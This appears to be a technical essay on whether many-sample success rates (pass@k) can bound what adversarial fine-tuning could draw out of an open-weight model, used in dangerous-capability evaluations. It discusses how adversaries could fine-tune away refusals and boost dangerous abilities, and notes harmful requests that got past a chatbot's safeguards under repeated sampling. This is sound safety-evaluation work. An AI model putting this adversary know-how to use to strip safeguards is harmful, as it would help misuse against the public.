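# Using many-sample success rates to bound what fine-tuning could elicit from a model

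## What pass@k measures and why evaluators want it as a ceiling

Before releasing a large language model, developers commonly test whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. These tests measure the model as it is at the time. But the developer may publish the model's weights, or a thief may copy them, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the weights, which are the billions of numbers set by the original training. It can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and can also make the model better at the dangerous work itself. Evaluators would like to know in advance how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make the model.

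*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. It concludes that evaluators should judge open-weight models by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and that ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, likewise holds that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

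The most direct way to find out what fine-tuning could elicit from a model is to fine-tune it as an adversary would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for the larger gpt-oss model before its release in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assuming an attacker with strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Few evaluators outside the big laboratories can do the same. It is much easier to run the unmodified model many times and count how often it succeeds, and pass@k is calculated from that count. If pass@k were also an upper bound on what fine-tuning could achieve, evaluators could bound the worst case without training anything.

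### Sampling and counting

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually differ. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. Lowering it favours the likeliest tokens even more, while raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

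So for a given task, prompt and settings there is some probability p that one complete attempt is correct. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of about 63% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Evaluators usually report the average over a set of tasks, which can hide large differences between them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. But the chances varied widely. On three problems printed as examples, a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and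 0.005.

Nobody observes p directly. Chen and colleagues' estimator, now the standard one, works by drawing n samples for a task, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Take n = 200 (the number Chen and colleagues used), c = 1 and k = 100. A random half of the 200 samples includes the one correct answer half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 1/200 into the first formula, which gives 0.39. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. The bias runs low, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows and random scatter in the observed rate then drags the average down. Someone looking for a ceiling can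 do without that.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on testing code-writing agents, requires that the estimator's samples be independent draws from the model and that n be reasonably large relative to k. The second condition matters because, in the extreme case where n equals k, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1.

Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as the score of someone who draws k answers and has an oracle pick the best. Their results for Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, show how much the oracle contributes. With a hundred samples per problem, Codex-S solved 77.5% of problems when the unit tests picked the answer, and 44.5% when the experimenters submitted the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. An attacker with no way to check answers would therefore get much less out of repeated sampling than pass@k suggests.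 The worry is that fine-tuning might remove the need for an oracle, by making the model give on its first try a correct answer that used to turn up on the eightieth.

### Ways to fine-tune, and from which model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects example answers written by people or other models and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. When the examples come from a stronger model, this is usually called distillation. Further pretraining instead trains the model to predict plain documents, such as textbooks, papers and code, token by token, as in its original training.

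Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using only problems and an automatic checker, without example answers. The model attempts a problem, and the checker returns 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the standard algorithms learn only from samples the model itself produced.

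An adversary can combine these. In *PRISM* (2026), a round of further pretraining raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning on top added another 8 to 12. Reinforcement learning without the extra pretraining did much worse and left most of the models near zero on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest.

The model that fine-tuning starts from also matters. A base model has been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions or refuse requests. The starting model is whichever one the adversary has, which is often a finished product. For instance, OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models extensively with reinforcement learning before releasing them, and Wallace and colleagues expected their extra training to produce targeted improvements rather than a dramatic general shift.

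Pass@k can differ a good deal between a base model and its released version. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer, so drawing more samples would have measured its refusals, not its knowledge of biology. Earlier reinforcement learning may also have narrowed the range of approaches a released model will try. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions once k was large. If the base model is also public, an adversary can start from whichever version is more promising, and a pass@k measured on the release leaves out that option.

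### The intuition behind a ceiling

Training a model on its own successes requires that it sometimes succeed. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each, and subtracts the group's average, so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less so. If every answer fails, every score equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. With groups of 16, a model that solves the problem once in a thousand tries will have a success in about 1.6% of groups, which is slow but workable. At one success in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success, and most training runs would end before reaching one.

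*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, calls this an informal "ceiling theorem" and labels pass@256 the "approximate ceiling for RL improvement". It considers a model with a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@64 of 80% a promising candidate for reinforcement learning, but says a model with the same pass@1 and a pass@64 of only 25% has almost no headroom. If pass@64 is less than one and a half times pass@1, the guide recommends first getting better data for supervised fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues similarly use the base model's pass@256 as a proxy for the best that reinforcement learning could achieve.

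This is a useful rule of thumb. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examined how reinforcement learning affects the recall of facts, and found that trained models did as well with one or two samples as untrained models did with 16 or 32. Most of the gap between them closed as the number of samples rose towards 256. The untrained models could already produce many of the answers, and training made those answers more likely to appear in the first few samples.

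Still, there is nothing special about 256 samples. For any task with a non-zero p, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, and Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random typing would produce a correct solution. A ceiling with unlimited k would hold for any kind of training but would be useless. A useful ceiling needs a finite k, and there is no obvious reason why a training run's limit should fall at the number of samples an evaluator can draw. A run that returns to the same problem at every stage makes far more than 256 attempts at it.

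The model also changes while it trains. Success on easier problems can raise its chance of success on harder ones, and the 256 attempts all came from the model before this training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that across checkpoints (saved copies from different points in pretraining), a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k afterward. But applying reinforcement learning directly to those early checkpoints raised pass@32 as well as pass@1 on grade-school mathematics problems. So pass@k can be a good predictor of where training will end up without being the limit the evaluator wanted.

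### Three claims under one name

"Pass@k is a ceiling" can mean at least three things, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest version of the claim is that pass@k bounds what RLVR can do. The argument that RLVR needs successes supports this version, and there is some evidence for it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted the problems that a trained model solved and its base model got wrong in all eight tries, then subtracted the problems for which the reverse held. The difference was very small. Eight tries are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, but more tries would only have strengthened the claim, since they could only have shown the base model solving more.

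The argument about successes does not support the much stronger claim that pass@k bounds all fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning, distillation and further pretraining don't require the model to succeed at anything first. In the paper that gave pass@k its usual estimator, Chen and colleagues report that GPT models of sizes comparable to the GPT-Neo models they tested solved close to 0% of the programming problems, with one sample or with a hundred. Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code, solved 28.8% with one sample. An evaluator who had treated the earlier pass@100 as a ceiling would have greatly underestimated what further training could achieve.

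A fair objection is that this fine-tuning was very large. It took 100 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues saw no improvement from starting with a pretrained model, only faster convergence. An adversary who can do that is close to being able to build the model alone. But if we exclude fine-tuning on this scale, the claim has to become something like "pass@k bounds fine-tuning within a given budget of data and computing", and whether it holds depends largely on the budget.

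The strongest claim, that pass@k bounds the danger a model poses, would not follow even from a perfect theory of fine-tuning, because the test tasks are only stand-ins for harm. A model that never completes a whole attack may still supply the one step at which a person was stuck, and a model with a high score may add little risk if existing tools can already do the same tasks. Tse and colleagues treat a model's capability as one of four considerations, along with the setting in which people use it, the actors who might misuse it and society's ability to withstand the harm. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes what an adversary could achieve by modifying the model from whether inputs met in real use might unlock dangerous behaviour that no test triggered. Repeated sampling on a fixed set of tasks is poorly suited to answering the second question.

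### Which way the number is wrong

A misjudged ceiling wastes some computing time for an engineer planning a training run, but for a safety evaluator, setting it too low is worse than setting it too high. If the ceiling is too high, the developer withholds weights or adds unnecessary safeguards, and researchers and users lose the benefit of an open model for a while. If it is too low, the risk goes unnoticed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind typically uses capability tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, so no mitigations are required. The paper warns that a bad actor "may put in much more effort than we do". If the argument fails for a model with public weights, the developer has no safeguards in place and cannot recall the model.

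It therefore matters whether a flaw in the measurement raises or lowers the score. Lucky guesses raise pass@k. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that when the space of possible answers is small, a large number of samples will eventually include a correct answer by accident. On a four-option question, blind guessing alone gives a pass@10 of 94%. A safety evaluator can tolerate this error because it overstates what a model can do, unless it grows so large that every model looks dangerous.

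Other flaws also lower measured pass@k, including refusals, as with gpt-oss, and a temperature chosen for single answers. A large batch benefits from more variety, so for one small Codex model the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100. A tight limit on answer length lowers pass@k too. In the comparisons in *What Outcome RL Buys*, base models often ran out of tokens before answering. Finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change that training made to pass@1, and the base models closed most of that gap on their own when given a higher token limit.

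A task can also be broken, with instructions that leave out something the grader checks for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers that with frontier models a 0% pass@100 "is most often a signal of a broken task ...". An evaluator hoping to show inability would want that same result. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes the grader, which at least establishes that a success would have counted.

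## What can be proved about the ceiling

No theorem limits unrestricted fine-tuning by the starting model's pass@k, and none could exist, because fine-tuning can in principle change every weight. With enough data, an adversary could train the starting model into a near copy of a much stronger model of the same size and design, and no measurement of the original would have ruled that out. That case is extreme, and an adversary who already has the stronger model would have little need for a copy, but smaller versions of it are routine. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer to a problem can get a model to reproduce it almost every time, even if the model would not have written it in a billion attempts before.

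A low starting success rate greatly slows reinforcement learning but barely affects supervised fine-tuning on a known answer. A language model scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If we treat a whole answer as one option with probability p, supervised fine-tuning increases ln p, whose slope with respect to the answer's score is 1 − p. This slope is largest when p is near zero. Reinforcement learning increases the expected reward, which here is p, and the slope of p with respect to the same score is p(1 − p). When p is one in a million, the slope for reinforcement learning is a million times smaller than the slope for supervised fine-tuning.

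Any provable ceiling on what fine-tuning could elicit has to assume something about the training, and how useful it is to an evaluator depends on whether an adversary's training would satisfy that assumption.

### Limits on how far probabilities move

Suppose training multiplies no answer's probability by more than some factor M. Write p0 for the starting model's success rate on a task and p1 for the trained model's. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct answers gives

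p1 ≤ M × p0

If we set k equal to M, pass@k is nearly the same thing as this limit. When M × p0 is small, pass@M is also about M × p0. The two differ most when M × p0 equals 1, where the inequality allows a success rate of 100% and the starting model's pass@M is about 63%. The ratio between those is about 1.6, so in every case

p1 ≤ 1.6 × pass@M (approximately)

A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a pass@100 of 9.5%, and training that makes any output at most M = 100 times as likely can raise its success rate to at most 10%. This bound is the closest thing to a theorem that supports treating pass@k as a ceiling. Evaluators can also use it to choose k, because drawing 256 samples covers only training with an M of up to 256.

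Nobody knows M before the adversary has trained the model, and M can be huge even when each change looks small. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if training multiplies the probability of every token in a correct 1,000-token answer by 1.01, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of about 21,000. Gains also compound across rounds of training. Six rounds that each multiply an answer's probability by ten make it a million times more likely.

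A milder assumption limits the average change instead of the largest one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting model is

D = the average of ln(π1(y) / π0(y)) over answers y drawn from the trained model

where π0(y) and π1(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The unit is the nat. If D is zero, nothing has changed, and each extra nat corresponds to a typical answer of the trained model having become about 2.7 times more probable than it was.

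To turn D into a limit on success, sort all possible answers into right and wrong. Merging answers into groups never increases the divergence, so

p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) ≤ D

The left-hand side is at least p1 ln(1/p0) − ln 2, because the entropy of a two-way outcome is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

p1 ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p0)

If the starting model succeeds at a task once in a million tries, ln(1/p0) is 13.8. With D = 3, the trained model's success rate can be at most 3.69/13.8, or about 0.27, which is far above the starting rate. This bound is nearly tight, because the unsimplified inequality gives 0.26, and a model that simply shifted probability from wrong answers to right ones would reach that rate. With D = 50, the formula gives 3.7, which doesn't constrain the success rate because a probability cannot exceed 1.

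A divergence of 13.8 nats is enough for perfect accuracy on this task. Suppose we discard every wrong answer the starting model might give and keep the right ones in their original proportions. The resulting model is always right, and its divergence from the starting model is exactly ln(1/p0). For a task with a success rate of one in a trillion, that is 27.6 nats. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/p0, a modest divergence is enough to make some very rare successes certain.

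Long answers quickly reach any fixed limit on divergence, because the divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If training shifts the model by 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token answer gives D = 3 and a 5,000-token answer gives D = 50. The same small shift per token therefore gives a useful bound for a short answer but not for a long piece of reasoning or a session of tool use.

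Much of that divergence may be unrelated to success. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. The models' divergence from the source of their training data grew in proportion to path length, but their ability to produce good answers within a fixed number of samples did not depend on length. The growth in divergence came from a small share of hard graphs that the models never learned. When D is large, this argument therefore cannot rule out that training has added a dangerous ability, but a large D does not prove that it has.

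Developers can add a penalty on KL divergence to their own reinforcement learning, but they can't make an adversary use one. After a training run, both limits help check how much of a gain the measured change in probabilities could explain. Using them before the run requires guessing how much the adversary's training would change those probabilities.

### The base model barrier

A different approach is to show that some improvements would take reinforcement learning too long. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) does this for a simplified language model.

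Their model writes an answer of N tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of k tokens. (In this subsection, k is not a number of samples.) A fixed function turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numerical features. Training adjusts only a single list of weights, which the model combines with the features to score each possible next token. This is like freezing a large network and training its last layer. Every prompt has exactly one correct answer, and some setting of the weights scores each correct next token at least a margin γ above every alternative, provided the text so far is correct.

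The trainer uses a basic policy gradient method, in the same family as GRPO. It has only an outcome reward, which is a pass-or-fail check on the entire answer. Answers that fail don't change the model. Random guessing would produce the right answer with probability 1/k^N.

On prompts where the base model already has a reasonable chance α of success, about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks are enough to bring that chance to 1 − ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the target ε is 1%, an α of 1% requires only about twice as many checks as an α of 100%.

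But the prompts in a set of tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the average error depends on the hard ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile at ε as the success rate that a fraction ε of the prompts fall below, where a prompt's success rate is the base model's chance of answering it correctly. If the likelihood quantile at 5% is 0.01, then all but the hardest 5% of prompts have a success rate of at least about 1%. An evaluator who has recorded successes separately for each task can estimate this quantile from the same data as pass@k.

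If L is the quantile, the trainer needs about (1/L + 1/ε)/γ² checks to bring the average error below ε with outcome rewards. If the base model does no better than blind guessing on the hardest prompts, 1/L becomes k^N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the answer length in tokens. This is the base model barrier. In one of the paper's experiments, k is 32 and N is 128, so k^N is more than 10^192.

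Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that, for some base models and features, every method that learns from outcome rewards needs about this many checks, so a better algorithm can't remove the barrier in those cases. Better pretraining doesn't remove it in general either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, there are problems on which any pretrained model of this type has a quantile no better than blind guessing. With many more examples, ordinary pretraining alone reaches an error of ε. But real base models have intermediate success rates, such as 1% or 10%, on many problems, and the same theory predicts quick gains on these.

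The barrier no longer applies if the checker can judge partial answers. With a process reward, the trainer learns after each token whether the answer is still on the right track. It can then try tokens for the first position until one passes, keep that token, and move to the second position. This takes around k tries for each of N positions, so the k^N term in the number of tries becomes N × k, which is 4,096 in the example above. If the base model is better than a blind guesser at choosing the next token, the trainer needs even fewer tries. The number then depends on the lowest probability the model gives to any token in the correct answer, rather than its probability of writing the entire answer.

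In the paper's synthetic experiment, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion for 4 of 32 groups of prompts. Outcome-based training left all four at zero through 4,000 steps, while process rewards raised their average. The paper also compares Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model trained for reasoning, with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained version did better across most of the difficulty range, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. Each estimate used only 64 answers per problem, so the true rate could still be a few percent.

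The positive half applies to any task that fits the assumptions, but the barrier is a worst-case result. It proves that no learner can do better on some problems, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous task is one of them. Training a real network can also change its features, so features learned on easy problems may help with hard ones. The whole argument also depends on the adversary being unable to check intermediate progress, yet programs produce error messages before they run correctly, and long projects usually have stages that someone can inspect. The paper assumes perfect process rewards, which are rare in practice, but an adversary only needs checks good enough to break a long search into shorter ones.

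### Coverage: samples, checks and computing

The idea behind the barrier appears in several other theories as coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. Their results appear to conflict on whether good coverage is necessary.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest factor by which any answer's probability differs between the starting model and the best model that training could reach. This is the M of the first bound, with the ideal trained model in place of the actual one. They count separately how many answers the learner must generate and how many it must have graded. In their central theorem, they prove a result for models with a simple linear form. Unless the learner has at least an eighth of all possible answers graded, it must generate a number of answers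 roughly proportional to the coverage factor, up to caps that depend on the other settings. The proof uses a case in which one good answer is hidden among a vast number of useless ones. The learner can search blindly through settings of the model's parameters, or keep sampling from the starting model until the good answer appears.

However, a learner that deliberately chooses informative answers can need only a small number of grades, and that number does not depend on coverage. Poor coverage increases the computing time instead. This would help an adversary whose checks need an expert or a slow experiment much more than one with an automatic grader and few processors.

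Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the position of an adversary who has no outside grader. In their version of sharpening, the model's own confidence replaces the grader, and training aims to make the model reliably give the complete answer to which it already assigns the highest probability. They measure coverage as the average, over prompts, of one divided by that answer's probability, so coverage is 100 if the probability is 1% on every prompt. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this figure. Drawing many answers, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this minimum. Once the most probable answer has a probability above one half, sampling is unnecessary, because picking the most likely token at each step will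 produce that answer.

Sharpening of this kind can only make a model produce its already likely answers more often. It cannot correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong, so on a task where the model rarely gives the correct answer, sharpening may lower the adversary's success rate.

Huang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage when the class of possible models has enough structure. This reduces the number of samples needed, which is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result about computing time. They show that, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, exploration methods of this kind, which change the training objective, cannot also run in a reasonable time in their setting. Anyone who relies on poor coverage in a safety argument is therefore assuming a limit on an adversary's computing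 budget, and should state that limit.

Pass@k itself has the firmest theory. Chen, Huang and colleagues define a coverage profile that asks, for each N, how often an answer drawn from a target model is at least N times less probable under the starting model. They prove that this profile determines how well best-of-N sampling can do, which with a perfect grader is the same thing as pass@N. On whether reinforcement learning also needs coverage they are more careful, and write that some form of it "is thought to be necessary". The profile also gives a more forgiving version of the first bound. If the trained model gives answers that became more than N times likelier only 2% of the time, then

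p1 ≤ N × p0 + 0.02

A few wild changes no longer ruin the bound. The evaluator still has to know something about a model that does not yet exist.

One form of fine-tuning comes close to obeying the sampling limit. Suppose the adversary draws N answers per problem from the starting model, stores them, and fine-tunes on the correct ones without sampling again. The chance that the store contains a correct answer to a given problem is exactly pass@N. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that if the answers needed are missing from the store, even a perfect optimizer with the right weights cannot recover them, and further passes over the same data don't help. Training is also limited when correct answers are rare. If they make up a thousandth of the samples and the target is to give them every time, a thousand stored samples are equivalent to about one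 sample from the target. But the theorem covers only models whose answers come from the store, and a real network can learn from the problems it solved and then solve others.

Successes in the sample also do not guarantee that reinforcement learning will teach the model to produce them reliably. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses tasks where the model must choose the right operation at every step. If the base model chooses poorly, wrong steps that sometimes lead to a correct final answer can earn enough reward that training settles on them. In a toy model with three possible actions, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) shows training reinforcing a common, mediocre action and overlooking a better one that was seldom sampled. A high pass@k may therefore overstate what a particular training run will achieve, though an adversary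 can change the algorithm and try again.

### Reweighting a fixed set of strategies

The most direct claim of a ceiling on RLVR comes from a theory of why it so often raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k below the base model's at large k. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a language model as a mixture of strategies. For every problem, the model picks a strategy at random using the same set of weights, and that strategy solves the problem with some fixed probability. Training changes only the weights, multiplying each by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success over all the training problems and τ grows with training. Strategies with high average success gain weight, and the rest lose it, because the weights must add up to 1.

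A small example with nine ordinary problems and one hard one shows the consequences. A common strategy solves each ordinary problem 80% of the time and never solves the hard one. A rare strategy solves only the hard problem, and does so 50% of the time. The base model uses the common strategy 90% of the time.

| | Base model | Trained on all ten problems | Trained on the hard problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|
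| Weight of the common strategy | 90% | 99% | near 0% |
| Success on an ordinary problem | 72% | 79% | near 0% |
| Success on the hard problem | 5% | 0.5% | near 50% |
| Average pass@1 | 65% | 71% | about 5% |
| Average pass@100 | 99.9% | 94% | at least 10% |

Training on all ten problems raises average pass@1 and lowers average pass@100. Liu proves that the base model must overtake the trained one at some k if two conditions hold. First, each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, so reducing any strategy's weight lowers success on those problems. Second, only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems, so success on those problems falls most. Liu concludes that reinforcement can move a model along the pass@k frontier but cannot widen it.

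Both conditions can fail, and Liu gives the exceptions. If one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, shifting weight to it makes no problem worse. If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, some problems may still get worse without the curves crossing. And if the model could keep separate weights for each problem, no problem would get worse, so the theorem is about interference between problems that share one set of weights.

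Some evidence suggests that real training works this way. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with several valid routes to a solution. The largest drop in probability was at the first number that commits the model to a route, but the model could still do the later arithmetic. When the experimenters inserted a short opening for a different route into the model's failed attempts, it reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. Such an abandoned strategy is hard to find by sampling, but an adversary could bring it back with a suitable prompt or a little training.

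The conclusion about the frontier is much weaker than it sounds, because the theoretical model assumes most of it. That model has a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training can't add a strategy, combine two into a third or make an existing one more reliable, so a problem that no strategy on the list can solve stays unsolved however long training lasts. Because the theorem rules out new strategies from the start, it can't show whether RLVR can produce them. The assumption also doesn't fit the measurements perfectly. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that RLVR mostly preserved what the base model could do but also made a few new problems solvable.

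The last column of the table matters more for safety because an adversary who wants one dangerous ability can train on that alone and accept that the model gets worse at everything else. The loss Liu describes is real, but it occurs on problems this adversary does not need to solve. In the example, training this way raises success on the hard problem from 5% to nearly 50%, which is still well below the base model's pass@100 of 99.4%. With fixed strategies and enough samples to include the rare ones, pass@k serves as a ceiling.

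### Long tasks made of short steps

A ceiling measured by success on whole tasks can be far below what training could elicit. Readers of Yue and colleagues' comparison between base models and their RL-trained versions raised this problem soon after the paper appeared. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the starting model has an independent 50% chance at each. It completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts. If training makes the model 98% reliable at each step, the chance of completing the task becomes 0.98^20, or about 67%.

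The starting model's pass@1000 on the original task is 0.1%, meaning that an evaluator who made a thousand attempts would have a 0.1% chance of seeing even one success. The trained model succeeds two times in three. When the starting model is measured step by step, with ten tries at each step, it succeeds at least once at a given step with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, and the product over 20 steps is 98%.

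| Starting model, 50% per step | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole task, one attempt | about 1 in a million |
| Whole task, pass@1000 | 0.1% |
| Product of the 20 per-step pass@10 scores | 98% |
| Whole task after training to 98% per step | 67% |

None of this conflicts with the bounds above. Going from 50% to 98% at a step requires a divergence of about 0.6 nats, so 20 steps require about 12. Over a task of 5,000 tokens, that is about 0.0024 nats per token, less than a quarter of the 0.01 considered earlier. As for M, doubling the chance of success at each of the 20 steps multiplies the chance of completing the task by 2^20, or about a million. Foster and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how much coverage of single tokens can differ from coverage of whole answers. The factor can be at most 2 at each token and still be at least 2^H over an answer of H tokens.

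To reach 98%, the adversary still needs some way to learn the steps. If it rewards only finished tasks, successes will be too rare for training to get started, but it can begin with shorter pieces. A five-step piece succeeds once in 32 tries, so about 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, which is enough for training. If the adversary can check every step, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 in all. Foster and colleagues prove that rewards on complete answers are sometimes enough. This holds if the value of a partial answer follows a sufficiently simple pattern and the learner can restart from any point in an answer. The resources the learner needs then depend on coverage of single tokens. The base model barrier therefore depends on the task's structure as well as the kind of reward.

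One reader concluded from the 20-step argument that nothing could be inferred from Yue and colleagues' results. Another replied that this went too far. If reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at steps it can already sometimes do, then performance on long tasks still has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is exponentially higher than the one for single steps. They added that stringing together many familiar steps need not produce anything remarkable, let alone the open-ended self-improvement some people expect from reinforcement learning. A third participant answered that any text has some chance of appearing if one samples long enough, so moving an ability from pass@k to pass@1 is a considerable feat when k is enormous.

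The reply is right about novelty, because the arithmetic gives no reason to think training will teach the model a step it could never do. But a safety evaluator usually cares whether someone can finish the task, and a harmful project made entirely of familiar steps does as much harm as an ingenious one. For that purpose, the whole-task pass@1000 in this example is wrong by a factor of about 700.

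The natural remedy is to measure each step separately, which can show inability as well as ability. If 19 of the steps have a 50% chance of success and the last has a one in a million chance, the product of the per-step pass@10 scores falls to about one in 100,000, and the evaluator can see which step holds the model back. But this requires a list of the steps, with a correct starting point and a way to grade each one. Real steps are also not independent, since an early mistake can spoil later work and a capable model may notice and repair it. The product is also not a strict bound on what training could achieve. If training can multiply the chance of success at each step by up to ten, a step at 50% can reach 100%, and the only provable ceiling for the original 20-step task is 100%.

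## Estimating success rates too small to observe

All the bounds on fine-tuning start from p0, the starting model's success rate. On the most dangerous tasks, an evaluator may have to estimate p0 from failures alone. If a thousand samples all fail, the measured pass@1000 is zero, but the true success rate could still be high enough to matter.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

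p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded, and it becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that seeing no cases does not mean a drug is free of risk.

If all 1,000 samples fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an adversary who made a million attempts would expect 3,000 successes. An adversary with a grader would need fewer attempts, because about one in 21 GRPO groups of 16 samples would contain a success, which is enough for training to start. Training that made correct answers 333 times as likely could bring the success rate to 100%.

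Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) lists the cost of one attempt at fixing a real software bug as $0.0072 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open-weight model, and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, three million attempts at a single task would cost about $22,000 or $510,000. Going from a thousand failures to three million raises the minimum divergence that training would need for perfect accuracy only from 5.8 nats to 13.8.

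Testing more tasks can tighten the bound on the average success rate, but not on the rate for each task. If a model fails 1,000 times on each of 100 tasks, the evaluator has 100,000 failures and can put an upper bound of 0.003% on the average success rate. The rate on any one of those tasks could still be 0.3%, and an adversary may care about only that task.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

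Since millions of attempts are rarely affordable, researchers have tried to predict pass@k at large k from a smaller number of samples. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that average pass@k, which they call coverage, kept rising over the whole range. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They modelled many such curves with an exponentiated power law,

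pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of tasks. The fit was poor in places, most noticeably on formal proofs. And all eight Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. There was no curve to extend, and by the rule of three, the success rate on any of those problems could still have been 0.03%.

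The power law was puzzling because, on a single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 attempts. Nearly all of that remaining failure comes from tasks with a success rate below 1%, because the model has almost certainly solved the others by then.

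More generally, if the density of tasks near a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. They checked the explanation on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests put repeatedly to leading chatbots. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a failure rate that fell faster than any power law. Every request got past its safeguards within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible tasks to slow the decline.

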